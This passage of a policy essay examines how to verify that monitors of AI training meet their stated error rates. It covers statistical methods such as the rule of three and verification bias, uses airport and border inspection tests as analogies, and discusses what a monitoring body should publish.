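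In reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but argues that any race to superintelligence creates this danger. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to reduce it through agreed steps of escalation, continuing talks about red lines, and verification. They would treat a large fleet of AIs designing their successors without human involvement as a clear reason to intervene. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check. They also argue that red lines needn't be exact, since the United States deters major cyberattacks on its power grid without saying precisely what would trigger a response.

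The first reply is fair, because governments could attack on bad evidence whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. Verification would also help by raising the likelihood ratio of the evidence. But vague red lines are riskier when a state acts pre-emptively. After an attack on a power grid, the victim at least knows something has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe MAIM as pre-emption, and under it a state may act as soon as it believes a rival's project poses an unacceptable risk. A complying state may not know which lawful activity will cross the line.

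Starting with covert sabotage makes each mistake less harmful but may make mistakes more common. If a covert cyberattack worked as well as a strike and had only a 1% chance of starting a war, the same formula would justify it at a 2.5% probability of guilt. At that threshold, 39 out of 40 targets would be innocent. The victims might also struggle to tell sabotage from the ordinary faults that often interrupt large training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this ambiguity useful because it gives an attacker cover, but it could also lead a state to blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate.

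## Testing whether a monitoring system meets its stated error rates

The limits in the previous section protect people only if the monitor's real error rates are close to the stated ones. An assessor can check the false-alarm rate by running the detector on lawful work, which is plentiful. The detection rate is harder to check because there are very few real violations to test it on, and a system in operation reveals only the violations it catches.

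### How much a clean record proves

A detector that raises no false alarms in n independent trials may still have a false-alarm rate, f, above zero. The chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use this rule, known as the rule of three, to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial has had.

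For continuous monitoring, n can be a length of time. Kimpson's signature check raised no alarm in 0.475 hours of declared inference, so the limit on its false alarm rate is 3 divided by 0.475, which gives the 6.3 an hour stated earlier.

Suppose a monitoring system's stated false alarm rate is at most one per 10,000 site-days, where a site-day is one site watched for one day. Supporting that claim takes 30,000 site-days without a false alarm, such as 1,000 sites watched for a month or 100 sites for ten months. A system whose true rate was exactly one per 10,000 would average three false alarms in that time and have only a 5% chance of passing. A system with one-tenth that rate would have a 74% chance.

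An assessor who thinks this too strict can allow a few false alarms and run a longer trial.

| False alarms allowed | Site-days needed to support a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

The assessor has to choose the row before the trial starts, because extending a failed trial until the results look good would give a bad detector several chances to pass.

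Thirty days at one site may all involve the same job, so they can provide far less evidence than 30 independent trials. A month of testing at 1,000 sites also does not measure the effect of a software update the next month. The trial should therefore cover different operators, chip types and times of year. The assessor also needs job records from the operators to tell false alarms from correct ones.

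The upper limit is the right number for deciding whether a detector passes, but it is a poor one for planning. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such cautious figures can backfire in later calculations, and recommend using everything known about the rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of violations and has raised no false alarms in 3,000 site-days, and that 1 site-day in 10,000 involves a violation. If the false-alarm rate is set at the upper limit of 1 in 1,000, 8% of alarms are real. With a mid-range estimate of 1 in 3,000, 21% are. A monitor that planned with the upper limit might ignore alarms that deserved an inspection.

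### Planted tests and blind monitors

An assessor can measure the detection rate by staging violations and counting how many the monitor catches. The operator of a declared data centre could arrange with the assessor to run undeclared training without the monitor's staff knowing. A front company could try to buy chips without a licence. A government could test the search for hidden sites by leaving a few lawful data centres off the list it gives the analysts.

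The rule of three also applies to misses. If the monitor catches all 30 planted violations, the assessor can be 95% confident that it would catch at least about 90% of violations of that kind. To support a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the assessor needs about 300 tests without a miss.

Without planted tests, an assessor can mistake a monitor that misses hidden training for a good one. When Kimpson's signature check used faulty recordings of the declared work, it missed all 188 episodes of hidden training that it had caught with correct recordings. It also raised no false alarms on declared work, compared with one when the recordings were correct, so an assessor who compared only false alarms would have chosen the version with faulty recordings. This can happen without cheating, because inspectors can accidentally leave a declared activity out of the recordings.

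A simple test using planted, undisguised training exposed the fault. The working version flagged all of the training, and the blind version flagged 0.17% of it.

A planted test can also be too easy. With a different fault in the recordings, the monitor flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but missed one disguised run entirely, so passing a test that used only undisguised training would have given false reassurance. The staged violations need to be as hard to spot as those a capable state would attempt, so people who did not build the detector should design them.

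### Undercover tests at US airports

Airport security has used planted tests for years. Undercover testers try to carry guns and fake bombs through checkpoints and record whether screeners stop them. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got these items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

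The checkpoints caught weapons in 3 of 70 tests, a detection rate of 4%. If the tests were independent and typical, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 12%, which is enough to show that detection was very poor. Seventy tests would have been too few to prove that the checkpoints caught 99% of weapons.

Roth (2015), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, testified that the Secretary summoned senior TSA leaders within 24 hours of receiving preliminary results. TSA opened a training academy and changed its procedures. When the inspector general's office repeated the exercise at 20 airports in 2017, screeners failed about 80% of the time, according to a source who spoke to ABC News. This was better than in the earlier tests but still very poor.

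Repairs took much longer. The inspector general's office made eight recommendations in September 2017, and TSA had completed one by June 2019, according to testimony from the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019). TSA had also set up a process for fixing weaknesses found by its own undercover tests. GAO found that testers had submitted nine weaknesses to this process since 2015 and that TSA had formally resolved none by September 2018. TSA sometimes took up to seven months to choose an office to start work on a problem. A monitoring body would need deadlines for repairs as well as a schedule of tests.

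Many of TSA's own tests were also too easy to recognise. GAO compared tests run by local airport staff with tests run by headquarters staff using the same scenarios. In three successive half-years, checkpoint screeners did better on the tests run by local staff. At one airport the local test coordinator stood at the checkpoint during tests, and at another a screener said that officers often recognised the test bag. A separate TSA team avoided recognition by choosing airports at random, testing several checkpoints at once and leaving after the first round, before word could spread. TSA began a new testing programme in 2020.

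### Violations that nobody flagged

Once monitoring begins, real cases also provide evidence, but it is misleading if inspectors investigate only alarms. Every violation they find will then be one the detector flagged, so the detector will seem to catch every violation. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so that group probably contains about 50 cancers. Scaling up the results to all the patients in each group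 gives 67 cancers detected out of 117, a detection rate of 57%.

An AI monitor can make the same correction by inspecting a random sample of unflagged sites. These inspections have to be as thorough as those that follow an alarm. If the monitor sends inspectors to flagged sites but only reads the paperwork of the others, it will still overlook violations and overstate its detection rate.

The correction is unreliable when violations are rare. In the medical example, finding one cancer instead of five among the 40 normal scans would raise the estimated detection rate from 57% to 87%. Suppose a monitor has caught one violator and inspects 300 of 9,900 unflagged sites without finding another. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged sites, or 99, could still be in violation, so the detection rate could be anything from 1% to 100%.

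A monitor needs both planted tests and random inspections. Planted tests can provide as many cases as the assessor has the resources to run, but only of kinds that the testers thought of. Random inspections can reveal a method of cheating that nobody had imagined, although they seldom find anything.

US border officials have used random checks to estimate how many violations they miss. In 1995 the Customs Service began COMPEX, a programme of thorough searches of randomly chosen travellers. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) gives the agency's estimates that it caught 15.3% of serious violations at land borders and 20.4% at airports in fiscal year 2000. Searches that officers chose themselves were 12.6 times as effective as random ones at land borders and 15.6 times as effective at airports. The officers were therefore good at choosing whom to search, yet they missed about four out of five serious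 violations, which the agency could not have known without the random searches.

GAO doubted that these figures were reliable. One inspector always chose people from the same queue, although there were two. At the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego, the programme left out pedestrians and bus passengers, who made up about a third of travellers, and some searches were cursory. The estimates also assume that a thorough search finds every violation.

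Officials later considered extending the programme to commercial trucks but decided against it. GAO reported in 2019 that violations are rarer among trucks, so the sample would have to be larger, and that each search takes longer. A treaty monitor would face the same difficulty with data centres. The border agency suspended the programme at land crossings in March 2020, when the pandemic cut travel. According to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the programme will not operate in fiscal year 2026, and officials do not know when it will resume.

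### What a monitoring body should publish

The table gives an invented annual statement for a monitor that tests 1,000 data centres every day.

| Figure | Result for the year | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 400 in 365,000 site-days | About one alarm per 900 site-days |
| Alarms confirmed as violations | 4 | Precision of 1% |
| Time to clear an innocent site | Median of 6 days; over 60 days in 5% of cases | About 20 cases lasted more than two months |
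| Complaints | 40 decided, 10 upheld | A quarter of the complaints were justified |
| Planted tests | 54 of 60 detected | Detection rate of 90%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 96% |
| Random inspections of unflagged sites | No violations in 60 | Up to 5% of unflagged sites could be in violation |

A monitor that could not detect dangerous development would raise few alarms, so its results in the first four rows would look excellent. Only the last two rows could reveal this failure. The monitor should publish counts as well as percentages, since "90% detected" is much weaker evidence after ten tests than after 1,000.

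A badly chosen statistic can hide poor detection. The US border agency has reported that more than 99% of private vehicles entering by land carry passengers who comply with the law. That figure mostly reflects how few travellers break the law, and it would stay high even if officers caught nobody. The agency considers the more useful figure, the share of serious violations it intercepts, too sensitive to publish.

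The US Code (2019) offers a better model by requiring the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report the number of major violations officers intercept at ports of entry and an estimate of the number they miss. Despite this requirement, DHS had no estimate of missed violations for 2021 or 2022 because COMPEX was suspended.

### Expiry dates and outside review

A detector that passes its tests this year may fail next year on new kinds of lawful work, as Canale's detector of malicious programs failed on unfamiliar tools. A monitor's permission to rely on a detector should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, or sooner if operators adopt new chips or training methods. Until the detector passes again, its alarms could justify a request for records but not an inspection. The monitor can avoid a gap by starting the new tests before the old permission expires.

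People outside the monitoring body should run or check these tests, because its managers have an interest in good results. The reviewers need access to the raw records, a budget that the monitor can't cut, and the right to choose the planted violations. US law sets a partial precedent by requiring GAO to review the border statistics every two years for a decade. GAO's 2026 review found that the department had omitted three of the 43 required measures from every report so far. By May 2026 the department had carried out only two of GAO's eight recommendations. Reviewers can expose a weakness, but someone else needs the power to make the monitor fix it, for instance by suspending a detector that fails.

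### Does publication help violators?

The usual objection to publishing error rates is that it tells violators how likely they are to escape. This can weaken deterrence. In the inspection game described earlier, an operator complies if the chance of inspection multiplied by the detection rate is at least 20%, assuming no false penalties. Suppose inspectors visit 30% of the time and operators believe that an inspection detects 90% of violations. Operators then expect a 27% chance of being caught if they violate, so they comply. If the monitor reveals that the true detection rate is 50%, that chance falls to 15% and violating becomes worthwhile.

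But governments also learn from the same announcement that they need to raise the inspection rate to 40%, which would restore deterrence even if the detector did not improve. Secrecy works only as long as violators overestimate the monitor, and a state planning a covert project has spies and can test the detector for itself. The parties left unaware of the detector's weakness may mostly be those relying on the monitor.

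Secrecy also makes it easier to leave faults unfixed. In 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that TSA had gone five months without responding to another classified audit of airport checkpoints, although undercover tests had raised serious concerns.

A monitor can publish its overall detection rates while withholding its alarm thresholds and which staged violations went undetected. An average over many kinds of test gives a violator little help in choosing a method. Outside reviewers would see the withheld details in confidence. If the overall rates would reveal a serious weakness, the monitor could delay publishing them until it had fixed the problem, but only up to a deadline set in advance.
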